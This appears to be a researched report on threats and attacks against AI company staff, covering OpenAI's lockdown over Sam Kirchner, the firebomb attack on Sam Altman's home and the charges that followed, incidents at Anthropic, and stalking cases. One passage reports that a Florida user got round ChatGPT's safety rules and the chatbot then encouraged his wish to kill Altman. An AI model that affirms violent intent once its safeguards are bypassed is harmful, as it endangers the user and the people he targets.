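Some of Kirchner's sympathisers thought he might be a danger to others as well as himself. John Sherman, a podcast host who had interviewed him in 2024, publicly begged him not to do anything violent and said violence would have terrible consequences for the movement.

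The abandoned phone is weak evidence of what he intended. A man might leave his phone at home because he was planning an attack and did not want police to track him, or because he was thinking of suicide or wanted to be left alone. Someone who no longer cares whether he lives can also be more dangerous to other people, because prison or death will not deter him. OpenAI could not safely have concluded from his friends' fears for him that its staff were in no danger.

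### Whether the lockdown was justified

OpenAI's decision looks sensible given what people knew that morning. A man who had spent more than a year trying to shut the company down had allegedly attacked a colleague, said he was finished with nonviolence, broken with his group, missed a court date and disappeared, all within six days. He knew where the offices were. His own allies were raising the alarm, and they had little to gain from making their movement look violent. OpenAI may not have known all of this when it sent its first message, but Stop AI was trying to pass on its concerns, and the police had received a call about threats.

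His earlier statements would not have reassured anyone who looked them up. The podcast had promoted its October 2024 episode with a quotation in which Kirchner said he was "willing to DIE for this" and wanted to find a prosecutor who would charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. The accusation was extreme, though he proposed to pursue it in court.

The evidence that he was about to attack was weak. Nobody had seen him with a weapon or near the offices, and he had been in contact with his friends the evening before. But weak evidence can justify a lockdown, because a lockdown does little harm. If the security team thought there was a 1 in 500 chance that he would turn up armed that day, restricting movement around the office for a few hours and giving staff an unpleasant afternoon would be well worth it to guard against a shooting. The same odds would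 not justify closing the offices for a month or having police detain everyone who had ever joined a Stop AI protest.

The order to hide badges and logos was even easier to follow. An attacker who wanted to hurt any OpenAI employee, but didn't know their faces, could easily identify one in the street by a lanyard or company hoodie. Hiding these would not have protected a well-known executive, or anyone the attacker saw leave by the front door.

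Telling the whole workforce did more serious harm, mainly to Kirchner. Employees needed his photograph to recognise him, but a message to that many people was likely to leak, and WIRED had it the same day. Within a day Stop AI had published his name, and before long strangers were discussing him as a possible killer. City Journal called him "an actual would-be assassin, perhaps armed". If he was hiding in a tent because he was frightened, he now had even more reason to stay there. OpenAI could have reduced this harm slightly by telling staff from the start how limited its information was. The later message that there was no active threat partly did this.

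The Atlantic's later interviews with named witnesses, along with a hospital document, strengthened the evidence for the alleged assault and the renunciation of nonviolence. The callers' reported talk of murder also made the threat sound more specific than OpenAI's message had. But his friends' later views, the absence of any known weapon, and the several weeks that passed without an attack made one seem less likely than it had on the day. These later facts do not make the lockdown a mistake, because the security team could not have known them at 11 a.m. and precautions against unlikely events usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

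### Kirchner's case since the lockdown

San Francisco police were still searching for Kirchner in early December 2025. *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), an article published by ynet on 13 July 2026, still described him as missing. The article is sensational, with a headline about activists preparing for war, and relies partly on The Wall Street Journal, so it is only moderate evidence that anyone had recently checked whether he was still missing. By late 2026 no news outlet appeared to have reported his return, arrest or death.

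The known charges against Kirchner all relate to the blockades. KQED reported in December 2025 that he was awaiting trial with Reichstadter and Kaufmyn for trespassing and other misdemeanours. When the case over the February blockade came to trial in 2026, Gazetteer SF described Kaufmyn as the defendant. There is no public report of a charge against Kirchner over the alleged assault on Hall or the alleged threats to OpenAI's staff.

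The warrant from 21 November is for missing a hearing in a trespass case, so calling him a fugitive, as some writers have, is fair only in a narrow sense. Police could probably still arrest him, because such a warrant normally stays in force until the person appears or a judge withdraws it.

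## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on Friday 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about 90 minutes later. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and other crimes, and as of 8 July 2026 no court had convicted him of any of them.

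The evidence is far better than in Kirchner's case because it includes video, physical evidence and a document Moreno-Gama apparently wrote. The main dispute is over his intent. Prosecutors say he came to California to murder Altman, while Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was in a mental health crisis and calls the case "a property crime at best".

The most detailed account is *Criminal Complaint* (2026), which FBI agent Villalobos swore to on 13 April. It gives the prosecution's version, includes only the facts needed to justify an arrest, and summarises what witnesses said instead of quoting them in full. The other main account, the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), is shorter but adds some allegations.

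### From Texas to OpenAI's headquarters

Moreno-Gama checked into a hotel near Union Square in San Francisco on 6 April, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. He spent the night of 8 April at a hotel in Redding, about 200 miles to the north, and returned to the San Francisco hotel on 9 April. The authorities have not said why he went to Redding.

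According to Villalobos, the attack on the house happened at about 3:37 a.m. The man ran away, and guards had reportedly put out the fire by the time firefighters arrived, according to DW. At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters, some three miles away. Video allegedly shows him taking kerosene out of a backpack and hitting the glass doors with a chair. Guards told investigators that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Villalobos gave only the gist of what the guards remembered, so Moreno-Gama's exact words may have been different.

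A deputy police chief said in ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) that the officers who arrested the suspect "immediately recognized him" as the man from the earlier attack. Villalobos also compared footage from the two places and concluded that the suspect appeared to be the man in both. The complaint calls the targets "Victim-1" and "Company-1", but OpenAI told Mission Local (2026) on the day of the attack that someone had attacked Altman's home and made threats at its headquarters.

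Prosecutors therefore seem to have a strong case that Moreno-Gama was the attacker. His lawyers have not publicly argued that the police have the wrong man, but his plea means that prosecutors must still prove that he did it.

### The document and the weapons

Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on Moreno-Gama. He also appears to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college in Texas that day. Villalobos described three parts:

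- "Your Last Warning", under Moreno-Gama's name, says that he "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. It advocates killing and lists the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors.
- The second part discusses the danger that AI poses to humanity and refers to "our impending extinction".
- The last part is a letter to Altman, for him to read "if you make it". It says that if he lives "by some miracle", he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

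The phrase "killed /attempted to kill" suggests that Moreno-Gama wrote at least that part before he knew the result. The letter is probably worse for him, because someone who only wanted to scorch a gate would have no reason to call Altman's survival a miracle. The time he sent the email could also matter, but the complaint does not give it. The email would be a statement of his plan if he sent it before 3:37 a.m., but if he sent it afterwards, his lawyers could more easily argue that he was exaggerating what he had done.

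The public has seen only extracts that the authorities chose. FOX 11's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported that the full text had not been released as of mid-April. The rest could contain further evidence of planning, or passages disordered enough to support the defence.

The District Attorney also alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas with a knife, a gun and ammunition. Villalobos did not list any of these among the things officers took from Moreno-Gama. Maxwell reported that, two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a firearm in a hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama, so he may have left the gun there. A defence lawyer could argue that a man determined to kill Altman would not have left his gun behind. Prosecutors could answer that he had chosen to use fire instead, and that bringing the gun shows he had considered using it.

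### The charges

Moreno-Gama faces 11 state counts and two federal counts. California law classifies a firebomb as a destructive device. The table shows the sentences the law normally allows for each count on its own. Prosecutors have also made allegations about his use of the device that could increase those sentences.

| Charge | Place | What prosecutors must prove about his state of mind | Possible prison sentence |
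|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted murder (two state counts) | Home | He intended to kill | Life with the possibility of parole if premeditated; otherwise 5 to 9 years |
| Igniting a destructive device with intent to murder (state) | Home | He intended to commit murder | Life with the possibility of parole |
| Possessing a destructive device with intent to injure (state) | Home | He meant to hurt or frighten someone, or to damage property | 3 to 7 years |
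| Possessing a destructive device in a public place (state) | Home | He had it recklessly or maliciously | 2 to 6 years |
| Arson of a gate (state) | Home | He burned it wilfully and maliciously | 16 months to 3 years |
| Attempted arson (two state counts) | Home and office | He wilfully and maliciously tried to start a fire | 16 months to 3 years |
| Possessing an incendiary device or flammable material (two state counts) | Home and office | He meant to use it maliciously to burn property | Up to 3 years |
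| Attempted criminal threat (state) | Office | He meant his words as a threat | Up to 18 months |
| Attempted destruction of property by fire or explosive (federal) | Probably the office | He maliciously tried to damage property used in interstate commerce | 5 to 20 years |
| Possessing an unregistered firearm (federal) | Not specified | He knew what kind of device he had | Up to 10 years |

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the state charges together carry 19 years to life. Only three of the 13 counts require an intent to kill, so Moreno-Gama could still face a long prison sentence if a jury agreed with the defence that this was a property crime. The main federal charge has a mandatory minimum of five years.

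Villalobos based the "unregistered firearm" charge on the firebomb, not on the gun that the defendant allegedly brought from Texas. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm for this purpose.

The other federal charge probably depends on what happened at OpenAI's office. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), which also involved a firebomb, the US Supreme Court held that the arson law behind this charge does not cover an owner-occupied home that is not used for business. Villalobos's complaint describes both attacks, but it is OpenAI that it says operates in interstate commerce. Moreno-Gama never lit a fire at the office, so prosecutors would need to show that his actions there went far enough to count as an attempt. Arriving with kerosene and a lighter, hitting the doors and saying he would burn the building down would be strong evidence of that.

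Prosecutors charged the suspect with an attempted rather than a completed criminal threat, perhaps because the guards who stopped him at the door were not afraid for long enough to meet the definition of the full offence.

### Whether he meant to kill anyone

To convict Moreno-Gama of attempted murder, a jury must find that he intended to kill someone and took a direct step towards doing so. Intending only to frighten Altman would not be enough. Neither would knowing that a fire might kill someone and not caring, although in California that can be enough for murder if someone dies.

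The strongest evidence of intent is the document, along with Moreno-Gama's alleged statement to the guards. The District Attorney also stresses that the attack came at an hour when Altman was likely to be asleep. The prosecution's case is weakest on the attack itself, because the attacker threw a single device, which landed on a gate, and ran away without trying to get into the house. When police arrested Moreno-Gama, he still had unused incendiary devices, which he may have been saving for the office.

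The small size of the fire does not rule out attempted murder. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses by ten feet is guilty of attempted murder if he meant to hit him. It also may not matter whether Altman was at home, as long as Moreno-Gama thought he was. Officials had still not said by 5 May whether Altman was there, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

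The second count of attempted murder, which concerns a security guard at the house, looks harder to prove. The published extracts from the document do not mention a guard, and prosecutors cannot prove intent to kill the guard just by proving intent to kill Altman. In *People v. Canizales* (2019), the California Supreme Court allowed juries to infer an intent to kill a bystander only if the attacker meant to kill everyone in an area around the main target. Burning down an occupied house could fit that description. A fire on a gate fits it less well, unless the jury concludes that he was trying to burn down the house and missed. The District Attorney alleges that he intended to murder "anyone in the house at the time", and his alleged remark about killing anyone inside the office gives that claim some support.

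Based on the public evidence, the charge of trying to kill Altman is serious and not obviously excessive, though it would look much weaker without the document.

### Why officials spoke of domestic terrorism

Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said when he announced the federal charges on 13 April that the investigation was only beginning. He said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted "to change public policy or to coerce government and other officials" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

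Local News Matters (2026) included the "if" in Missakian's statement about domestic terrorism, but some reports dropped it. Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *If I am going to advocate for others to kill*, quoted Missakian as saying that the authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that the authorities were already treating the attack as one.

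Domestic terrorism has a definition in federal law, but it is not a crime that prosecutors can charge on its own. The act must be a crime that endangers human life and takes place mainly in the United States. It must also appear intended to do at least one of the following:

- intimidate or coerce a civilian population;
- influence government policy by intimidation or coercion;
- affect what a government does through mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.

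Neither the two federal charges nor the state charges require prosecutors to prove any of these aims. Villalobos's complaint uses the term only in describing the agent's own work and experience.

Officials' use of the terrorism label is understandable, and most people would probably use it for this attack in ordinary speech. Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked the head of a company because of his beliefs about its technology, carried a list of other people in the industry, and urged others to join him. Matt Cobo, the FBI's acting head in San Francisco, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious".

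The attack fits the legal definition less clearly, because Altman is a private citizen and the published extracts contain no demand for a law or threat against an official. Prosecutors could argue that the attacker wanted to frighten everyone who runs or funds an AI lab, but a court might doubt that a few hundred executives and investors are "a civilian population". Prosecutors could also find demands for government action in the unpublished parts of the document.

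The label could greatly lengthen the sentence. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend much longer terms for certain crimes, including this kind of arson, when the offender meant to influence or retaliate against a government by intimidation or coercion. The recommended term would start at about 17 and a half years, even for someone with no criminal record, although the judge could impose less. This rule is narrower than the general definition because frightening civilians is not enough. Prosecutors would have to connect the attack to the government, and nothing they have published so far clearly does.

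### Psychosis, belief and intent

After Moreno-Gama's first court appearance on 14 April, Diamond Ward, his public defender in the state case, said that Moreno-Gama had a history of autism and mental illness. He had been attending community college and working at a pizzeria. His parents said that they had been trying to get him effective treatment and that he had never been arrested before. In July, Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

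Jenkins's statement in April that she had no evidence of a mental health problem looks out of date. By July a court had heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis serious enough to make him eligible for treatment instead of trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). News reports did not name his condition, and a diagnosis made after an arrest does not prove that he was psychotic on 10 April. The claim of psychosis comes from his lawyer, and neither side has published a psychiatric report. Autism is not a form of psychosis and would not by itself explain the attack.

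Jenkins gave a different account in Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, describing "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be" and tried diligently to carry it out. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people with psychosis can book hotels, buy kerosene and follow a plan over several days. A sense of mission can come from an ideology, a delusion or both.

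Suppose a student who has worried about AI for two years, and has always argued for peaceful remedies, becomes psychotic. He hears a voice telling him that only he can prevent human extinction, and he sets out to kill an executive. His beliefs explain whom he chose and his illness may explain why he turned to violence, but he still intends to kill. Another man, who may be just as ill, might throw a firebomb at the executive's house without intending to kill anyone, because he is convinced that the house is empty and that the fire will drive out a demon.

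California law makes a similar distinction. A defendant can use evidence of mental illness to argue that he did not in fact intend to kill or did not premeditate. Insanity is a separate defence with its own plea. The defendant must show that, because of a mental disease or defect, he could not understand what he was doing or could not tell that it was wrong. There is no public report that Moreno-Gama has entered that plea.

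To prove attempted murder, prosecutors do not have to show why the defendant acted, although a motive makes it easier to persuade a jury that he meant to kill. Hatred of AI is as consistent with wanting to scare Altman as with wanting to kill him. It is also poor evidence of psychosis, because many sane people, including prominent researchers, believe that AI could cause human extinction. The reference to a divine sign is slightly better evidence, but many religious people talk that way.

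Ward also said that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. He had posted about 34 messages on PauseAI's forum, where he had no official role. A sudden change from peaceful advocacy to violence would fit either a mental health crisis or a decision to give up on peaceful methods.

Ward's claim in May that her client had no "desire to harm" is the least convincing part of the defence. If the document is genuine, he wrote that he wanted Altman dead. Illness is much more likely to explain that wish than to show he never had it. It could still persuade a jury that he did not premeditate the attack, or lead a judge to give him a shorter sentence.

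### The diversion option

Mental health diversion lets a California judge pause a prosecution while the accused gets treatment, usually for up to two years in a felony case. If the treatment goes well, the judge dismisses the charges. The accused needs a qualifying diagnosis, and the illness must have played a significant part in the alleged crime. The judge must also be satisfied that treatment is likely to help and that the person would not pose an unreasonable risk to the public.

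A charge of attempted murder does not automatically rule out diversion. A judge granted it to a California father accused of trying to kill his family by driving off a cliff, and by July 2026 a court had dismissed the charges against him.

Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking diversion in June, according to Maxwell. But after the hearing on 8 July, his public defender said, without giving a reason, that they were not pursuing it "at this time". They may have expected to lose, since a judge had already called him a danger to the public. They may also have wanted to challenge the attempted murder charges first. State diversion would not have ended the federal case, so he could have completed treatment and still faced a minimum of five years in federal prison. The defence can probably ask for diversion later.

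### The woman who phoned the hotel

In June 2026 it emerged that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's San Francisco hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. Maxwell reported that the call led police to consider whether Moreno-Gama had been coordinating with someone, and the article's headline called the woman a "potential co-conspirator".

Police have good reason to investigate the call, because the woman knew where he was staying two days before the attack. She may be able to explain his trip to Redding. But the call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit a crime. A relative, a friend or someone he had met that week might ask for a late checkout without knowing why he was in California. The charges prosecutors announced in April do not allege that he had an accomplice.

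No outlet appears to have reported that police identified the woman, arrested her or ruled her out. ABC7 San Francisco did not mention her in its July report on the case. Police have found no connection between Moreno-Gama and reported gunfire at Altman's house two days after the firebomb attack, according to ABC News.

### The state and federal cases

The two prosecutions are running separately:

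- 13 April 2026: state and federal prosecutors announce charges, and FBI agents spend several hours searching Moreno-Gama's home in Texas.
- 14 April: in state court, Judge Kenneth Wine orders him held without bail and forbids him to contact or go near Altman, OpenAI or other AI executives if he is ever released.
- 1 May: he makes his first appearance in federal court. His federal lawyer, Jodi Linker, does not seek his release but reserves the right to do so later. The judge sets a preliminary hearing for 12 May.
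- 5 May: he pleads not guilty in state court, and the judge grants his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation.
- 8 July: the state court hears about his diagnosis and sets a preliminary hearing for 19 August, after he asks for more time.

At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence to send someone to trial. The prosecution does not have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a ruling in its favour would be weak evidence that a jury will convict. The August hearing was still the defence's first obvious chance to challenge the claim that Moreno-Gama meant to kill.

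As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no published report of what happened on 19 August or at any later state hearing. News coverage also doesn't give the result of the federal hearing set for 12 May, which may never have taken place because a grand jury indictment would have made it unnecessary. Both prosecutions were still under way on 8 July. News outlets would probably have reported a dismissal of the attempted murder charges, so a postponement or a routine order to stand trial seems more likely, but confirming either would require court records.

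## Threats by aggrieved strangers at Anthropic and other companies

Some people who have frightened staff at AI companies had no known objection to AI. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal described two such cases from police records. In one, a man in Anthropic's lobby said an executive was going to be killed. In the other, a job applicant who had used a false name allegedly threatened employees' children over a supposed theft. By contrast, Sam Kirchner had campaigned against OpenAI for more than a year before the lockdown, and Daniel Moreno-Gama had apparently predicted on a blog that AI would cause human extinction, according to Fortune.

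### Causes, grievances and delusions

Someone with a grievance thinks that a company or one of its employees has wronged them personally, perhaps by turning them down for a job or closing their account. The wrong may be real, exaggerated or a delusion, which is a false belief that no evidence will change. Someone with a cause, such as stopping the development of AI, wants to change things for many people and picks a target who represents the problem. Threat assessors use the term "fixation" for a preoccupation with a person or dispute so intense that it crowds out the rest of someone's life. Campaigners, rejected applicants and people with psychosis can all become fixated.

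A security team needs to look for campaigners and rejected applicants in different places. Campaigners usually write in public and know other campaigners, who may raise the alarm, as Stop AI's members did about Kirchner. A rejected applicant may have no blog or allies, but the company may already have the evidence in a recruiter's inbox. The danger from campaigners is greatest around events that anyone can see coming, such as a stock market listing or a big product launch, while an angry applicant might be most dangerous during a private crisis, such as an eviction, which is harder to foresee.

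The likely victims also differ. The document that police allegedly found on Moreno-Gama listed AI executives, board members and investors, most of whom had probably never heard of him. Someone with a personal grievance is more likely to endanger a junior employee who signed their rejection letter or answered their complaint.

This is only a tendency, because some people blame everyone at a company for what it did to them. In April 2018 a woman who believed that YouTube was suppressing her videos and cutting her income went to its offices in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. She shot and wounded three people, then killed herself. A team that watched only YouTube's political critics would have missed her. Police in a nearby city had found her asleep in her car the night before and let her go. Her father said he had warned them that she hated YouTube, while the police said he told them she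 was upset with the company but gave no hint of violence.

Motive also affects what a company can usefully do. It can sometimes end a grievance with a refund, an explanation or a single patient manager who handles all of the person's messages. It has nothing similar to offer someone who wants it to stop building AI. Concessions are unlikely to help someone who is delusional, and a friendly reply may convince him that he was right. Medical treatment is more likely to help. Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, set up in 2006, brings police officers together with psychiatric nurses and doctors to deal with people fixated on the royal family or politicians. It often tries to get them into care instead of prosecuting them.

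The motive matters much less once someone starts preparing an attack, whether over human extinction or a job rejection. Motives can also be mixed, as they may have been in Moreno-Gama's case, or unknown. Police caught two suspects in their twenties after the gunfire at Altman's house two days later, but Fortune reported on 14 April that it was unclear whether they had been targeting Altman.

### The man in Anthropic's lobby

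The lobby incident happened on 15 April 2026, five days after the firebomb attack. The man was carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Executives Are Hiring Security as Backlash Toward AI Gets Violent* (2026). He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone.

He may have meant his words literally, whether he was passing on a rumour or describing a delusion, or he may have been disguising a threat as a warning. A sincere warning about somebody else's plan is not a criminal threat under California law, even if it frightens the person who hears it. The guard could not have known which it was, and had good reason to take it seriously so soon after the attack on Altman's home.

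The envelope shows that the man had a particular executive in mind before he arrived. That is more worrying than an unplanned outburst, but someone with a genuine warning might also put it in a letter to an executive. No outlet appears to have reported what the envelope contained.

PetaPixel wrote that the man "snuck into" the headquarters, which makes him sound more like an intruder than the other known details do. Its article briefly summarizes the year's incidents and gets at least one of them wrong. In mid-July, it described the man accused of attacking Altman's home as "currently on trial", but the state court had not yet held a preliminary hearing.

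Police had a record of the encounter, but how they dealt with the man is not publicly known. As of 5 December 2026, there appear to be no reports of an arrest, a charge or a real plot against the executive. Police could have acted without opening a criminal case. California lets them take someone to hospital for up to 72 hours if a mental disorder seems to make that person a danger to themselves or others.

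No public information connects him with the AI safety movement or suggests that he was afraid of AI. One possible explanation, given the timing, is that news of the earlier attack led him to visit because he feared for the executive. Moreno-Gama had appeared in court on 14 April, and his alleged list of AI executives was widely reported. An anxious or delusional person who followed that coverage might well have concluded that Anthropic's leaders were next.

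### The job applicant who allegedly threatened children

The job applicant's case looks more like an ordinary grievance. The applicant allegedly believed that a theft had taken place and threatened employees' children over it. Applicants to technology companies sometimes come to think that an interviewer has taken their idea, and this may have been such a complaint. It may also have been a delusion, or a dispute with some basis in fact. The allegation comes from a police record, which shows what someone told the police but does not prove that it happened.

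California's criminal threat law covers fear for immediate family, so a message telling an engineer that the sender will stab her daughter outside school tomorrow could be a crime against the engineer, even if the daughter never learns of it. "Your kids will pay for what you stole" is vaguer, and prosecutors would have to rely on the circumstances to show that the sender meant serious violence. A company seeking a workplace restraining order can also ask the judge to protect named members of an employee's family.

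The false name would have made the risk harder to judge. Investigators cannot look up someone's criminal record, address or history of buying guns until they know who that person is, and a court order is of little use against someone nobody can find. But job applicants usually leave an email address and a work history, and some have appeared on a video call, all of which can help identify them. The false name is weak evidence of violent plans, because people also use false names to hide a criminal record or a previous rejection.

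No arrest, charge or restraining order in this case appears to have been made public, and it is unclear whether the police identified the applicant. The stated complaint was about a theft and fear of AI played no apparent part, so a bank or a film studio could have received the same threat.

Anthropic may have known about one or both of these people beforehand. In The American Prospect, investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw quotes the Journal's finding that the company's security staff were already tracking "several individuals involved in incidents reported to police". This suggests that some of them had contacted the company or worried its staff more than once, but it does not show that the man in the lobby or the applicant was among them.

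### Customers who blamed the company for its chatbot

Some threats have come from people upset about a chatbot. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the man typed a threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke, after getting frustrated with Claude's answers. According to Common Dreams, the Claude user who had talked about a rifle said he was not serious either, and police did not arrest him.

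Other users have been angry at losing a chatbot they loved. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days, after many users complained that they had lost a friend. That November, TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, reported that OpenAI employees were getting threatening messages from users who feared losing the model permanently.

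This is weak evidence because the digest looks machine-written and attributes the claim to someone at a different company, not to an employee. It also gives no example of a threat. It describes a large number of direct messages demanding the model's return, many of them apparently written with AI, and some may have threatened only to cancel a subscription. Hundreds of angry messages can still frighten the person who receives them, and they make it easier to overlook one from someone dangerous.

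In a much more serious case, a 35-year-old man in Florida developed an intense attachment to "Juliet", a character he talked to through ChatGPT. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed her because she had revealed her powers, according to Futurism's *Suicide By Bot*. He told the chatbot in graphic terms that he wanted to kill Altman, and he began to suspect that the company was taunting him and that many of its executives were Nazis. By then he had got round ChatGPT's safety rules, and it encouraged him, telling him "You should want blood" and "You're not wrong."

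He never reached anyone at OpenAI. Police in Florida shot him dead in April 2025, after his father called them for help and he came at officers with a knife. No report says he tried to travel to California.

The man had some dark ideas about AI. His father told WPTV, a local television station, that his son had been using AI to write a novel about elite corporations taking over the world. But the man was also trying to create an AI that would mimic the human soul, and he was furious with Altman because he thought OpenAI had destroyed one. His grief for a chatbot was very different from the AI safety movement's fear of what the technology will do. His family was far better placed than a guard in San Francisco to notice that he was becoming dangerous.

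### Stalking cases and restraining orders

The best documented recent stalking case at a large technology company involved Apple, which is not usually counted among the AI labs. In January 2022, a California judge granted Apple a temporary restraining order against a woman it accused of stalking its chief executive, Tim Cook, for more than a year. She allegedly emailed him photographs of loaded handguns and trespassed at his home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple and CEO Tim Cook are granted restraining order against alleged stalker* (2022). Other reports said she claimed Cook was the father of her children, which suggests a fixation on him rather than a grievance about Apple's products.

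Apple's lawyers told the judge that they believed the woman was armed, in Silicon Valley and planning to return to Cook's home. The judge found the threat credible and granted the order the day after Apple applied. NPR's *Apple's Tim Cook wins restraining order against woman, citing trespassing and threats* (2022) reported that the order barred her from having a gun, entering Apple's properties or contacting any Apple employee, and that she could be jailed if she disobeyed. Judges usually grant temporary orders after hearing from only one side, so the finding did not establish that she had done everything Apple alleged.

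The order protected receptionists and shop assistants as well as Cook. That is sensible, because someone who cannot reach a well-guarded executive may target an employee who is easier to find.

Restraining orders do not always prevent violence. In 1988 a former employee of ESL, a defence contractor in Silicon Valley, shot and killed seven people at its offices. He had stalked a colleague for years, and he attacked the day before a court hearing on her restraining order against him. The killings helped persuade California to pass the first stalking law in the United States two years later. A company that seeks an order should therefore take extra care around the hearing, when the person may feel humiliated or cornered.

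The public record at the other large AI companies is thin, and most of what exists predates the current AI boom:

- **OpenAI:** no stalking prosecution or workplace restraining order protecting its staff appears in published reports. The known court orders are those against the Stop AI protesters and the no-contact order against Moreno-Gama.
- **Google DeepMind:** nothing appears to have been reported beyond the peaceful hunger strike outside its London offices. The YouTube shooting took place at another Google business.
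- **Meta:** in 2011 a California judge granted Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, a temporary restraining order against a man who had repeatedly tried to contact him and was reportedly seeking money. No case involving Meta's AI staff appears to be public.
- **Microsoft:** in 1998 a court convicted a man who had threatened to kill Bill Gates, then its chief executive, unless he paid several million dollars. No recent case connected with AI appears to be public.
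- **xAI:** Elon Musk, its founder, said in July 2024 that two people had tried to kill him in the previous eight months and that police had arrested them near the Texas headquarters of Tesla, his car company. He did not connect them with xAI, and no case involving its staff appears to be public.
- **Nvidia:** no such case appears to be public.

This does not show that staff at these companies are safe. Victims often don't go to court, companies rarely announce that someone is stalking an employee, and a petition in a county court may go unnoticed unless a reporter happens to look. News outlets are also much less likely to report an order protecting an unknown engineer than one protecting Tim Cook.

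Two recent court cases involve OpenAI but not threats of violence against its staff. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued the company over her former boyfriend, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). In the other case, a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. As of October 2026, a judge had ordered the engineer to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

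### Effects on ordinary employees

Guards and receptionists face much of the immediate danger because they are the first people an angry stranger meets. A guard dealt with the man in Anthropic's lobby, and guards stopped Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's doors. Threats against employees' children are frightening in a different way, because staff can leave their badges at the office and avoid the front entrance, but those precautions don't protect their children at school.

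Few employees have spoken publicly about the threats. One AI worker in Silicon Valley, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of losing their job, compared the hostile mood to the 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. No lab appears to have said how many of its staff have received threats, or whether any have moved or resigned because of them.

Unusual security messages to staff can have causes other than threats. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic told all its staff by email that it was best to work from home. Boguslaw reported that it did so because the security guards at its offices had authorised a strike over pay.

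## Whether threats have become more common

Threats against people at AI labs have probably become more common since 2025, but nobody has published a count that proves it or shows how large the rise is. Most available figures measure something else, such as hostile posts about data centres, threats to local politicians, or what Americans tell pollsters about violence.

### What a count would need

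Whether threats have become more common depends partly on what counts as a threat. The man in Anthropic's lobby may have been delivering a warning, and Sam Kirchner apparently never threatened OpenAI directly, so careful people could disagree about whether either case counts. A fair comparison also requires a consistent counting method and periods of equal length. A tally that uses only police reports for 2025 but adds social media posts for 2026 could rise even if threats did not.

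They also need a denominator, and the right one depends on the question. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff and receives 10 threats one year, then has 4,000 staff and receives 20 the next. Threats have doubled, but the average employee's chance of receiving one has halved.

AI's critics are becoming more threatening only if threats are growing faster than the number of critics, which has also grown. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which the share of young Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, an increase of about two-fifths. If threats from that age group also rose by two-fifths over that year, its angry members made no more threats per person than before.

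Few cases have been published. Leaving out protests, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been the targets of two or three threats or attacks in 2025, and five or six in 2026 up to 5 December. The 2025 cases include Kirchner and the Florida man who told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill Sam Altman. The 2026 cases include a customer seeking a refund, who wrote in June that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol. The totals are uncertain because accounts differ on when a Claude user wrote about having a rifle and having Dario Amodei "in his sights". *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) puts it in August 2026.

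This looks like roughly a doubling, but reporters have had much more reason to look for such cases since the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. The numbers are also so small that one or two cases make a large difference. Four days after that attack, Fortune described it as part of "an escalating pattern of violence". Its other examples included gunfire at an Indianapolis councillor's home, but also a town near St. Louis where voters had removed council members over a data centre, which is not violence.

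### Police records and the effect of reporting more

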